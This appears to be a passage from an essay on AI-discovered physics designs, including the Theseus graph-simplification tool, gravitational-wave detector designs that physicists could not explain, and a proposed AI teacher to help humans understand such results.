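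The algorithm, Theseus, represents an optics experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and removes every line the experiment doesn't need. The physicists can usually understand the remaining graph immediately. In one case they saw why a design for entangling simple quantum systems worked, and extended it to more complicated systems themselves.

Gravitational-wave detectors designed by AI have been harder to understand. With Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, Krenn used AI to find more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than the ones people had developed over decades. The group could calculate how the detectors would behave, but after half a year of analysis they still didn't understand the main idea behind the designs.

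This is a problem for Sullivan's claim that link uncertainty is the main obstacle. The physicists don't understand why this arrangement works better than others, yet there is little doubt about how the calculations relate to the world. The calculations use well-tested physics and don't depend on the program that found the designs. Surplus parameters aren't the problem either, because the designs were not fitted to data.

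Krenn expects more cases like this and calls the prospect the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America. He considers it unacceptable for physics to contain solutions that physicists can't understand, but thinks new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Krenn and Champion propose an AI teacher that would answer questions, draw diagrams and set exercises. They point out that people learn from each other by talking, without looking at each other's neurons, and doubt that looking inside an AI system is the best way to learn from it.

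An AI teacher could give people an explanation that is simple and persuasive but wrong. For the detectors, at least, physicists could test the explanation by trying to use it to improve a different detector, then calculating whether the improvement is real.
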